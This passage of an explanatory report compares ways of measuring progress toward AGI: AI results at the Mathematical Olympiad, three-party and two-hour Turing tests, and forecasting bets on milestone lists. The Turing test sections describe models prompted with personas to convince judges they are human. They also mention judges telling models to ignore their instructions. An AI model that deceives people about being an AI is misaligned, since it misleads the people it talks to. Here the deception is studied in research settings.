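| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | 28 | Two to three days of computation | Gowers and Myers | Not an official entry |
| Google's Gemini (2025) | 35 | Students' time limit; computing power not validated | IMO coordinators | The president confirmed the score, as quoted by Google |
| OpenAI's model (2025) | 35 | Computing power not validated | Three former medallists chosen by OpenAI | Not an official entry |
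| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 (2026) | 42 | A set time limit | IMO organisers, according to the company | Reported, but mostly on the company's word |
| Huawei's Celia (2026) | 42 | A set time limit | IMO organisers, according to Jurnalul | Reported, but mostly on the company's word |
| Das's four systems (2026) | 42 each | No figure reported | Claude-based agents | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Cline's test (2026) | 42 | $3.23 | Unofficial | No |

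### Why the 2025 gold was weak evidence of new abilities

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 golds revealed little about AI progress. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who scores problems on a scale where 5 is very easy by olympiad standards and 50 is "brutal". An olympiad paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 the first five problems had ratings of 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth had a 50. Only one other paper since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below.

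AI systems could already solve problems as hard as the first five. Google had announced in May 2025 that Gemini solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Solving five problems rated 25 or below therefore didn't demonstrate a new level of ability. Failing the sixth was equally uninformative, because it was much harder than anything an AI had solved. A system could have improved a great deal since 2024 and still have scored 35 points.

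Epoch AI also looked at the proofs. Problem 3, the hardest one that the systems solved, concerns a function that must satisfy a divisibility rule for every pair of positive whole numbers. Trying prime numbers is an obvious step that reveals most of the solution. Problem 6 was easy to understand, but the tempting answer of 4048 was far from the best possible, and no language model found the right answer.

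Problem 1, the easiest for people, was awkward for the AI systems. It asks about covering a triangle of dots with straight lines. A person can see that if there are at least four lines, one of them must cover a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, and repeating this leads to a simple case with three lines. The AI systems needed paragraphs of algebra to prove the same step. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of spatial intuition. If that is right, it is a small example of a jagged profile within a single exam.

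Publicly available models did much worse. MathArena, a project that tests language models on newly released contests, gave the 2025 problems to models released before the contest. All scored below 40%, less than half the points needed for gold. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved Problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5 in the best of its four attempts. For each attempt, it generated 32 candidate solutions and compared them in pairs until one was left.

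The public models may have been closer to the experimental models than these low scores suggest. A proof with one serious gap loses points even if its main idea is right, and MathArena judged that models could improve a lot by fixing relatively minor logical errors. Epoch AI also mentions a UCLA professor's claim that he got a gold-level performance from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a better harness and no extra training, though nobody had independently verified this.

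The experimental models' main advance was in reliability. Each had one submission per problem, and its five proofs contained no logical gaps. The 2025 paper was easy and the gold cut-off was therefore high, so one badly flawed proof would have meant silver. By contrast, the British student in 2026 could get almost nothing on two problems and still win gold.

This partly answers the commenter who expected AI to master maths by practising against proof-checking software. Google's and OpenAI's models wrote their 2025 proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check with certainty. The proofs had to meet a standard that experts recognise but cannot fully write down. Many professions have such standards, though few are as precise or as widely agreed as the standard for a valid proof.

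### Why a medal is better evidence than an exam score

An olympiad result avoids the main weaknesses of MMLU. Experts read the whole argument, so lucky guesses and bad reasoning earn few marks. The problems are also new, so a system cannot have memorised their solutions.

A system may still have seen problems that resemble the new ones. One commenter on the $500 bet guessed that a person who had read every published olympiad problem would find at least a couple of familiar ones on a new paper. Others replied that serious contestants already work through dozens of books of old problems, and that adapting an old solution still takes a lot of reasoning. Familiar problems help both students and machines, but a machine can read far more of them, so it may need less originality to reach the same score.

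Scientific American also objects that AI systems often write many solutions and submit the one they judge best, which is like letting several students work separately and then hand in their best answer. Students would probably score higher under this rule too, so it is misleading to say that a machine beat a particular student. The objection matters less for deciding what the machine can do, because picking the right proof from among wrong ones is itself a mathematical ability, and the machine did it without help.

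The full marks in 2026 also removed Epoch AI's main reason for discounting the gold. The 2026 paper had problems that were hard for strong students. The British team came equal eighth out of 117 countries, yet only one of its six members solved Problems 3 and 6, and the other five scored at most one point on each. A system that solves all six problems can do the hard ones as well as the routine ones, so if the marking was sound, the 2026 result is much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than the 2025 one.

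It is still evidence about mathematics, and developers had strong reasons to train their systems for this contest. A game designer who commented on the $500 bet thought that, relative to how hard each is to teach a person, contest maths would be much easier to teach a language model than game design. Medals can't settle this, because a system would be likely to win gold whether or not it could design a good game.

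Xiaohongshu's own researchers seem to agree that the contest leaves a lot out. They describe it as a short task with an easily verified result, unlike tasks such as renovating a flat, where the client's wishes change and there is no agreed way to mark the outcome. Because even a difficult proof doesn't require a system to notice that a client has changed her mind, they have built a separate test of 200 everyday tasks, including travel, lawsuits and job hunting, with a median simulated length of 29 days.

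### From contest problems to research

Even within mathematics, a contest tests only part of the work. In the discussion of the $500 bet, a former member of the South Korean team described two differences between olympiad problems and research. The intended solution to an olympiad problem takes no more than about a page, because students have to find it within the time limit, while a research proof can be any length. Olympiad problems also have known solutions, whereas a researcher may spend months trying to prove a statement before discovering that it is false.

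Another commenter thought the second difference was small for a machine, which can look for a proof and a disproof in parallel for only about twice the effort. This is right for a single, clearly stated question, but when the statement is slightly wrong, the researcher also has to work out which nearby statement is true and worth proving.

The difference in length could matter more. The former Korean contestant rated the difficulty of high-school problems at 1, olympiad problems at 100, typical research problems at 10,000 and the hardest research problems at 1,000,000. The contestant also rated ordinary research and development work at 1,000 and work that could transform the world at 100,000. These numbers are one person's intuition, but they match a common view that an olympiad medal is roughly halfway, on a logarithmic scale, from school maths to typical research.

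A commenter with experience of both olympiads and research thought the gap between an olympiad gold medal and transformative research was quite small. The commenter thought that the hardest research problems take 100 to 1,000 times as long as olympiad problems, and that AI could close the gap with 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power and a similar effort to collect training data. Someone else argued that research is sometimes easier than the hardest olympiad problems. In some areas a mathematician can make a lot of progress by knowing many earlier results and combining them in straightforward ways, and a language model has been trained on more of those results than any person has read.

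People who accept the first commenter's estimate should treat a gold medal as a sign that transformative AI is near. Those who think research needs abilities that no contest rewards should change their forecasts much less. Results from research itself could show which group is right, but more medals can't, since both groups already expected AI to win them.

Testers can measure some of what the olympiad leaves out. They can include false statements and see whether a system disproves them, or use unsolved problems like those in Epoch AI's collection. Difficult benchmarks such as FrontierMath require more specialised knowledge than an olympiad does, but in all of these tests the testers still choose the questions.

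Choosing which questions to work on is a large part of a mathematician's job, and no result in this section measures it. A mathematician also has to invent useful definitions, decide when to abandon an approach, and judge whether a theorem would interest anyone if it were true. These skills are hard to test because they take much longer to evaluate than an olympiad proof, which judges can check in an afternoon. Mathematicians may need decades to find out whether a new question was worth asking.

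## The Turing test, from five minutes to two hours

Unlike an olympiad, which has six fixed questions, a Turing test lets a judge ask about anything and follow up on a suspicious answer. The test comes from a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing, who began with the question "Can machines think?" He considered thinking too hard to define, so he replaced the question with a game.

In Turing's game, an interrogator first exchanges written messages with a man and a woman to decide which of them is the woman, while the man pretends to be her. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. He also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) notes that this figure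 was a separate prediction and not part of the criterion, although people often treat it as the pass mark.

A machine that fools 30% of interrogators fulfils Turing's prediction, but to meet his criterion it would have to fool them as often as a man does. Measuring that rate requires also playing the game with a man and a woman, a step that modern versions usually skip. They set a machine against a person, and both claim to be human. An interrogator who can't tell them apart will be right half the time, so the usual pass mark is 50%.

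For decades people mostly played the game in contests. The best known was the Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019. Its organisers never awarded the silver medal, which was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation. The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, recalls that fooling the judges depended on imitating human typing errors, perhaps more than on showing intelligence. A definition tied to a contest is only useful while the contest keeps running, and Metaculus' forecasting question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* closed as "Ambiguous".

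At another event, in 2014, the organisers claimed a pass for Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had bet $20,000 that a machine would pass a Turing test, but according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran an online two-party version in which each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. Judges accepted GPT-4, with its best prompt, as human in 49.7% of games, and real people in only 66%. In this format, a score near 50% doesn't show that a machine is indistinguishable from people, because a suspicious judge can call every partner a machine.

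The same researchers then ran a three-party version and released the first results in 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes the experiments. An interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen and had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Conversations lasted up to five minutes, and a typical one contained eight messages.

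The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. The study included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were making an effort. If they had guessed at random, all four machines would have scored about 50%.

Jones and Bergen used a basic prompt to tell each language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also included the game's instructions and some recent news. In some games, they gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa a longer prompt with instructions to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

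| System | Chosen as the human by undergraduates | Chosen as the human by Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person in 73% of the games in which it had a persona. Without the persona, it fell short of the usual 50% threshold but still exceeded the 30% in Turing's prediction. ELIZA came within three points of 30% among the Prolific workers, so a program doesn't need to be very capable to fulfill the prediction.

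Jones and Bergen argue that the persona prompt doesn't make the result a trick, because every AI system needs some instructions, and a language model with none would simply admit to being an AI. They also point out that the machine had to seem more human than a real person in at least half its games, which superficial tricks alone could not achieve. But GPT-4.5 knew the aim of the game and still did badly until it was given a persona. In an interview for UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models can appear human but are worse at working out what that takes. This limitation matters for a definition of AGI, because much of a person's competence is working out how to approach a task.

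The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested intelligence in the usual sense, through knowledge or reasoning, in only 12%. They were most accurate when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the model to ignore its instructions. They were also often right when they judged a witness human because it didn't know something. Some judged ELIZA human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

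Passing this version of the test is weak evidence that AGI is near. LLaMa-3.1 also passed it, and hardly anyone considers LLaMa-3.1 close to AGI.

### Whether more time or better judges would have caught it

Five minutes may not be enough to find a machine's weaknesses, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific workers and conversations of exactly 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

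The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% among Prolific workers to GPT-5's 59% could come from the extra time or from the change of model. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison because it was tested in both versions. It fell from 65% to 56%, but that could be chance, since there were only about 150 games in the longer version and slightly fewer in the shorter one. In the original experiments, interrogators also did somewhat better against LLaMa in longer games. These results hint that more time helps interrogators, but with three times as long, they still couldn't reliably identify either language model.

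*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) used discussions among several users. People picked the human discussion over the AI-generated one 61% of the time, and the length of the discussions had no significant overall effect on their accuracy. But they could only read the discussions, while an interrogator can use extra time to ask better questions.

A score of 73% also makes it unclear what "indistinguishable" means. An interrogator who always reversed their first verdict would have correctly identified GPT-4.5 in 73% of games, so the conversations must have contained some information about who was who that interrogators were misreading.

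A machine can pass a Turing test because its text is no different from human text, or because the text is different and the judges miss the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these two cases in *Beyond pass or fail*. In two series of experiments, they asked 3,824 human judges to tell a person's answer from an AI's, using answers to short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings. They also trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, typos and punctuation. It identified the source correctly 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, so the texts were becoming more alike but were still easy to separate.

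People did much worse. On a sensitivity scale where 0 means guessing, they scored 0.77 when asked to find GPT-5's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the human one. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks as the judge. The answers were short and the judges could not ask questions, so the result doesn't carry over directly to conversations. But it shows that people can miss differences that a program detects easily. Whether a machine passes a five-minute test may therefore depend on what ordinary people know about machine writing at the time, and they may learn to recognize it better.

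Other versions of the test have had mixed results. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) ran 72,191 tests across six tasks, including conversation, describing pictures and estimating colours, and found that the gap between people and AI was narrowing. The machines were further behind in speech. *Human or Machine?* collected 2,968 judgements of spoken conversations, and none of the nine systems it tested passed. A text-only test leaves out timing, tone of voice and the other cues that made those systems easy to spot.

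### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under the terms in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Turing had left many details of the test open, so the two men needed to set rules.

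*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives these rules in full. A committee chooses three judges and three people to compete with the computer. The judges must not know any of these people. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The people and the computer may all invent their life stories. A session consists of at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass.

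The computer must pass two tests. First, it must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Second, the judges rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. With these invented rankings, it would narrowly pass the second test.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
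|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Person X | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Person Y | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Person Z | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The computer ties with persons Y and Z, and ties count in its favour. If Judges 1 and 2 also declare it human, Kurzweil wins, even though Judge 3 ranked it last.

The bet's rules require human judges whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even an external one, and this requirement has become more important since 2002. It appears to bar a judge from asking an AI system for its opinion. If GPT-5 can spot machine-written conversation as well as it spotted machine-written answers in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the ban makes it easier for Kurzweil to win.

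### The long, informed, adversarial test

The wager doesn't require the judges to know anything about AI. Matthew Barnett, who has written several forecasting questions about AI, wrote a stricter version that does, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). Passing the Turing test is the only condition in this question, while some other questions about AGI combine it with further conditions.

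"Long" means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that all the judges and human participants have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to identify the AI and the human participants to prove they are human. The question resolves when someone publishes a credible account of an AI passing a well-designed test.

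The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, that means ranking above at least one person, who can differ from judge to judge. If one of four judges ranks the AI fourth out of the six candidates, another ranks it fifth, and the other two rank it last, the AI passes, even though half the judges spotted it and none thought it especially human.

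This is a generous pass mark. If the judges couldn't tell the AI from the humans, each would put the AI last only one time in six, and it would pass with a panel of four about 98% of the time. If judges correctly named the machine 45% of the time, they would be doing almost three times as well as guessing, but it would still pass with a large panel. The same machine would fail by the standard of Jones and Bergen's experiment, which requires that interrogators do no better than chance.

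The rest of the protocol makes the test difficult. An expert judge who knows a kind of question that current models get wrong can spend two hours asking variations of it. The human participants also know what machines do badly and can deliberately show that they can do it.

| | Jones and Bergen's main experiments | Kurzweil–Kapor wager | Barnett's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 5 minutes | 2 hours with each judge | At least 2 hours |
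| Judges | Students and paid online workers | Three people, chosen by a committee | Experts on AI and its failures |
| Human participants | From the same groups as the judges | Three people, told to respond in as human a way as possible | Experts trying to expose the machine |
| Pass mark | Judges no better than chance | Fools two of three judges and ranks level with or above two of three people | Half the judges rate it above at least 20% of the people |

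Nobody appears to have run a two-hour trial under either set of rules by December 2026, so no one can say that AI has failed the long test. Jones and Bergen still described tests of an hour or more as future work in their May paper.

In October 2025, the median estimate of 175 forecasters on Metaculus was that an AI would first pass it on 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. That estimate predates the 15-minute results and the stronger models of 2026. At about the same time, 525 forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass a Turing test under the wager's rules before 2030, in answer to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In December 2025, the expected year for an AI to pass a high-quality adversarial test was 2032 in Manifold's market *AGI When?*.

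These forecasts depend partly on whether anyone will organise a test. Kurzweil and Kapor's rules provide for a final session in 2029, whereas Barnett's question has no organiser and no deadline before 2100. Even if forecasters thought the two tests equally hard, this could explain much of the gap between an 85% chance before 2030 and a median only a few months before then. One commenter on the Manifold market thought the most likely way to settle any of these questions was for Kurzweil or Kapor to concede without a test.

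### What two hours can add

A longer conversation gives a machine more chances to make a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives itself away in one of every 100 replies and that the judge always notices. In Jones and Bergen's tests, each witness typically gave about 4 replies in the five-minute version and 11 in the 15-minute version. At the pace of the 15-minute version, a two-hour conversation would include about 88. The machine would get through five minutes without a mistake 96% of the time, 15 minutes 90% of the time, and two hours 41% of the time. To go undetected by half the judges for two hours, it would have to make a mistake less than about once in 127 replies.

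The judge can also use the time to test abilities that exams mostly miss. For example, the judge could explain a new card game in the first ten minutes, play it an hour later, and then change a rule to see whether the candidate adjusts its strategy. The judge could also ask a candidate who claimed to have grown up by the sea to explain, much later, why they never learned to swim. Because the judge invents the questions on the spot, the system can't have memorised the answers.

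Remembering the conversation is probably the easiest part. At the same pace, two hours would produce about 176 messages, or at most 53,000 characters under Jones and Bergen's limit of 300 characters per message. Current models can process much more than that at once. Learning a new skill and keeping an invented life consistent are harder, and they are better reasons to run the longer test. But a two-hour test can't show whether a system would still remember the card game next month.

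Using judges who know the person being imitated is another way to make the test harder. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one of themselves from ten years of private messages. When it competed with that author's friends, who were also imitating the author, judges who knew the author picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the actual author, they picked the author in 13 of 20. Both results could easily be chance, but with more rounds this version would test whether a system can keep up a particular person's identity.

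### Objections to the test

The most common complaint is that the test rewards deception. Jones told UC San Diego that for the models it is "a game about lying". A company might sensibly train its system not to lie about being an AI, and a commenter on *AGI When?* argued that Kurzweil should therefore lose under the literal terms of his bet, since nobody would build a system willing to lie that much. The reply is that lying convincingly requires social understanding, to predict what the judge expects, and the ability to keep the lie consistent for two hours. This supports treating a pass as evidence of ability, but if a system fails because it won't lie, a forecaster learns almost nothing about its other abilities.

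Some critics reject the comparison with people altogether. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, summarises an article in *Science* which argues that researchers largely abandoned the test years ago, but that its focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussions of AGI. The article objects to judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person. This is a fair objection to treating imitation as the goal of AI, but anyone who defines AGI as matching people needs some comparison with people.

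A system can also fail the test by outperforming people. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* mentions that ChatGPT may give itself away by replying too quickly and with too few spelling mistakes. Jones and Bergen dealt with speed by adding a delay that depended on the length of the messages. Knowing too much is a more awkward problem, because the machine has to pretend not to know things. Kapor could in principle win his bet because a computer was obviously cleverer than any person, but a Manifold commenter recalled someone arguing that claiming a win that way would go against the spirit of the bet.

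Refusals create a similar problem. Workers recruited through Prolific were more likely than students to ask witnesses to say something taboo, and a commercial model that declines will stand out from a person who complies. Testers can solve this by using a version of the model without those restrictions, or by telling the human witnesses to decline the same requests. If they do neither, a judge can identify the machine by its developer's refusal policy, which has nothing to do with its intelligence.

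Results also depend on the quality of the judges. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) lists the difficulty of standardising the test among its usual criticisms, and Jones and Bergen's results support this. LLaMa with the persona scored 65% when Prolific workers were the judges and 45% when the judges were students, who could ask each other about local matters such as where to eat on campus. In the 2023 study, people who knew more about language models and had played more games were better at detecting AI, but knowledge of the models made no consistent difference in the later experiments. None of these experiments specifically recruited experts, so they can't show how Barnett's judges would do.

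In a forum discussion of *Large language models pass the Turing test*, one judge who had tried the researchers' website described how he identified the machine in two messages. He wrote "Hi" followed by "how many words are there in this sentence?" The machine answered eight and repeated that answer when he asked whether it was sure. The person gave the correct answer, nine, and seemed annoyed at the follow-up. Newer models would probably count correctly, so expert judges need to know the weaknesses of the particular system they are testing.

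The same judge had said that AI shouldn't count as passing the Turing test until it passed something like Barnett's test. Another commenter replied that AI had already met the conditions Turing gave in 1950. The judge accepted this point about what "Turing test" means, but kept the stricter version as his measure of AGI. That seems right. The five-minute result supports a claim about short conversations with strangers, which matters for fraud and spam, and a forecast about AGI can still use a much harder test.

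### Ng's work-based version

In Ng's Turing-AGI test, an AI or a skilled professional gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and software such as Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the test subject, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback from the judge along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. It doesn't have to deceive anyone, so it can pass even if the callers realise that it is a machine.

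Ng wants the test because he thinks businesses set a low bar for AGI and then claim it is close. He says this misleads students, who avoid subjects they expect AI to make pointless, and executives deciding where to invest. He thinks the public takes AGI to mean a computer that can do most or all knowledge work. He argues that developers end up tuning their systems, at least indirectly, to any published set of questions. A judge who designs the work in secret avoids this problem, as the judge in a Turing test does. Ng would be glad if every system failed, since that would reduce the hype.

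The proposal comes closer than a conversation does to measuring what employers care about, and it tests learning directly, but it isn't yet precise enough to settle a bet. Ng doesn't say how many kinds of work the AI must do, how skilled the person should be, or who compares the results. A system could match a good call-centre operator and fail at bookkeeping, so one success would not support a claim about most knowledge work. Testing ten jobs for three days each, with one person and one machine per job, would take 60 working days before anyone compared the results, and one professional per job would be a very small human baseline.

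## Lists of milestones: a 2022 bet and two forecasting questions

Any single test can turn out to be easier than it looked, and a trick that gets a system through one test is less likely to get it through several different ones. Some bettors and forecasters therefore use lists of tests, both to bet on the speed of AI progress and to define AGI.

### A bet on seven events

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong claimed there was a more than 30% chance that AI systems would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, to raise the alarm. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu called the claim strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it.

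Barnett and Besiroglu named seven events and said that no more than one would occur. Anyone who disagreed could bet at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or at 3:1 in the pair's favour with a deadline of 1 January 2030. Tomás B., a LessWrong user, took the earlier date, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the later date and put up $1,500 against the pair's $500.

At those odds, Helm-Burger would gain on average only if the chance of two or more events by 2030 was above 75%. Barnett thought he would probably lose, but he put the chance below 75%, so he considered the bet worth taking.

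Two of the events use datasets that Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, also helped create. MATH contains competition-level maths problems for high-school students. APPS contains programming problems, and the bet uses the competition-level ones. The bet counts a problem as solved only if the system's first program passes every test case.

| Event | Exact condition | Barnett's later judgement | Status in December 2026 |
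|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Above 80% in every subject | Guessing earns 25%, so 80% doesn't show high competence | Not established; errors in the answer key may put it out of reach |
| Expensive training run | More than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices, for one model | Computing power was doubling every six months, and 3.5 more years of that would easily be enough | Not established |
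| MATH | Above 90% without a calculator or the ability to run code | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods | Almost certainly met |
| APPS | Above 80% on competition-level problems | Wrong programs could pass all the test cases | Not established |
| Olympiad gold | Christiano's rules for the IMO Grand Challenge | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty | Met in 2025 |
| Dishwashing robot | Washes, unloads and stacks dishes in under 120% of the average human time, with an error rate below 1% | Barnett still thought they were right about this one | Not established |
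| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most drivers cover more than that in a lifetime, so the bar was low | Not established |

The olympiad gold and the MATH score would have been enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose. Christiano accepted the 2025 gold, and models that can write proofs for five olympiad problems should have little trouble with the school competition questions in MATH. Both events therefore almost certainly happened before the earlier deadline.

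The conditions for the robot and the car require evidence that companies don't necessarily publish. The robot's makers would have to report how often it fails and show how long it takes to stack at least ten dishes, and they could not program its movements in advance for a particular arrangement. A video of a robot emptying one dishwasher would not count. If the bettors disagreed about whether a robot qualified, they would email the first author of the paper or video and ask.

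The Tesla condition requires figures from the company that include mistakes a human driver prevented. A low crash rate with a driver ready to take over would not be enough, since the driver may have prevented many crashes that the software would have caused.

Barnett and Besiroglu's MMLU condition required 80% in every subject. It may be impossible to meet honestly, because errors in the virology answer key would limit even a perfect virologist to about 67%. A system could reach 80% by reproducing those errors, but the bet excludes results from systems trained on the test questions. Barnett dismissed this milestone as too easy because the average score was rising quickly, but the average can pass 80% while some subjects stay below it.

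### Why the bettors conceded

A few months after Barnett made the bet, a Google model did much better on MATH than earlier systems. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 deadline and 25% for the 2030 one, so at the agreed odds he expected to break even on both bets. In November he said he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

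Barnett didn't think he had lost yet, but he conceded because he expected to lose and thought that any win would rest on a technicality. When a commenter counted the MMLU milestone as met, he pointed out that GPT-4's 86.4% average didn't show that it had reached 80% in all 57 subjects. One of the winners took the money but reserved the right to return it if progress stalled. In February 2025, traders in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a Manifold prediction market on the original terms, still put Barnett's side's chance of winning at 8%.

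When Barnett looked back at the list, he was shocked at how poor his reasoning had been on almost every item. He hadn't looked through the MATH problems before betting. He had relied on people who called the dataset difficult, including its creators, and on examples bloggers had picked. When he finally downloaded it, he found many problems that only required putting numbers into a formula, including some that Wolfram Alpha, a website that does calculations, could solve.

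He had also misread the record of past scores. The best result on MATH had been only 6.9%, but it came from GPT-2, which was already old and small. Nobody had trained a larger model on the problems, so the low score was weak evidence about what the best models of 2022 could do.

Barnett estimated that about 80% of the problems were routine. A system that solved all of those would need to solve only half of the rest to reach 90%. If he had spent an hour with the dataset, he would have seen that the threshold was much easier to reach than it sounded.

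Barnett concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy and made his median date for AGI only a few years earlier. A commenter thought he should have moved it further, because if models had been able to solve such problems all along, their abilities had been greater than people realised, which was also a reason to expect AGI sooner. Both are partly right. Someone who thought MATH required mathematical insight should now treat a high score as weaker evidence of AGI, but the result should still lead anyone who thought models couldn't do routine algebra to expect faster progress.

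The other mistakes were similar. DeepMind's paper on AlphaCode, its programming system, had revealed the problem with APPS, but Barnett had missed it. He wanted the Tesla milestone to represent human-level driving, but had not worked out how rarely people make major mistakes at the wheel.

### What losing the bet showed

In hindsight the terms looked generous to the takers, but only two people ended up with a bet. One LessWrong user suspected that many people who talked about short timelines didn't really believe in them, but there are more ordinary explanations for the lack of interest. Helm-Burger stood to gain $500 on $1,500 over almost eight years, which is less than 4% a year even if he was certain to win. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe also has little use for money afterwards.

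The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky solved this second problem in their bet about the end of the world by having Caplan pay at the start. Yudkowsky must repay a larger sum if the world still exists in 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu instead offered a series of two-year contracts to address the long wait.

Several commenters also said the bet didn't test the claim it was answering. The original post gave dangerous AI a probability of more than 30%, and a person could believe that without being 75% sure of two milestones by 2030. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should give them a much higher probability.

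This is reasonable for the exams, but less so for the physical tasks. The original post argued that self-driving and handling objects depend on understanding video and controlling machinery, while dangerous AI might only need to be extremely good at software engineering. One commenter thought an AGI could take over every country on earth before it could wash dishes. If so, an AI's inability to wash dishes is weak evidence that AGI is far away.

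The seven events on the list were also not fully independent, because slow AI progress would make all of them less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each event has a 50% chance of occurring by the deadline. If the events were independent, the chance that at most one occurred would be about 6%. Now suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each event has an 80% chance if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Each event still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that at most one occurs rises to about 29%.

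Because the events in this example are connected, one success also makes it 80% likely that progress is fast, and raises the chance of each of the others from 50% to 68%. It therefore made sense for Barnett to lose confidence quickly after the MATH result, even though no milestone had yet been met.

Losing the bet led Barnett to change his forecasts, but he did not adopt those of the original post. He distinguished between AI that could "score very highly on college exams" and AI that would "radically transform the human condition". Over about two years, his median date moved from around 2030 to 2025 for the exams and from around 2070 to 2047 for the transformation.

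The later date moved by 23 years and the earlier one by only five. But between 2021 and 2023, his expected wait for the exams fell by more than three-quarters, from about nine years to two, while his expected wait for the transformation fell by about half, from 49 years to 24. He still expected the transformation to come more than two decades after the exams.

Barnett expected the long gap because regulation, war or other setbacks could delay the effects of very capable software. He thought the single most likely date for the transformation was around 2034, but his median was 13 years later because there were so many possible causes of delay. Another user argued that he should now accept the original claim of three to seven years, since he had conceded a bet meant to test it. But the bet tested whether the milestones were near, and someone who was wrong about that could still be right that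 passing exams doesn't quickly transform the world.

### Metaculus' two definitions

Two Metaculus questions use lists to define AGI itself. The easier one, about "weakly general AI", opened in January 2020. An early version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, lists four conditions that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. The conditions in the harder question, about the first "general AI", only have to be ones that at least some people could meet. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has a copy of the harder question from February 2026.

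| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver medal | Reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
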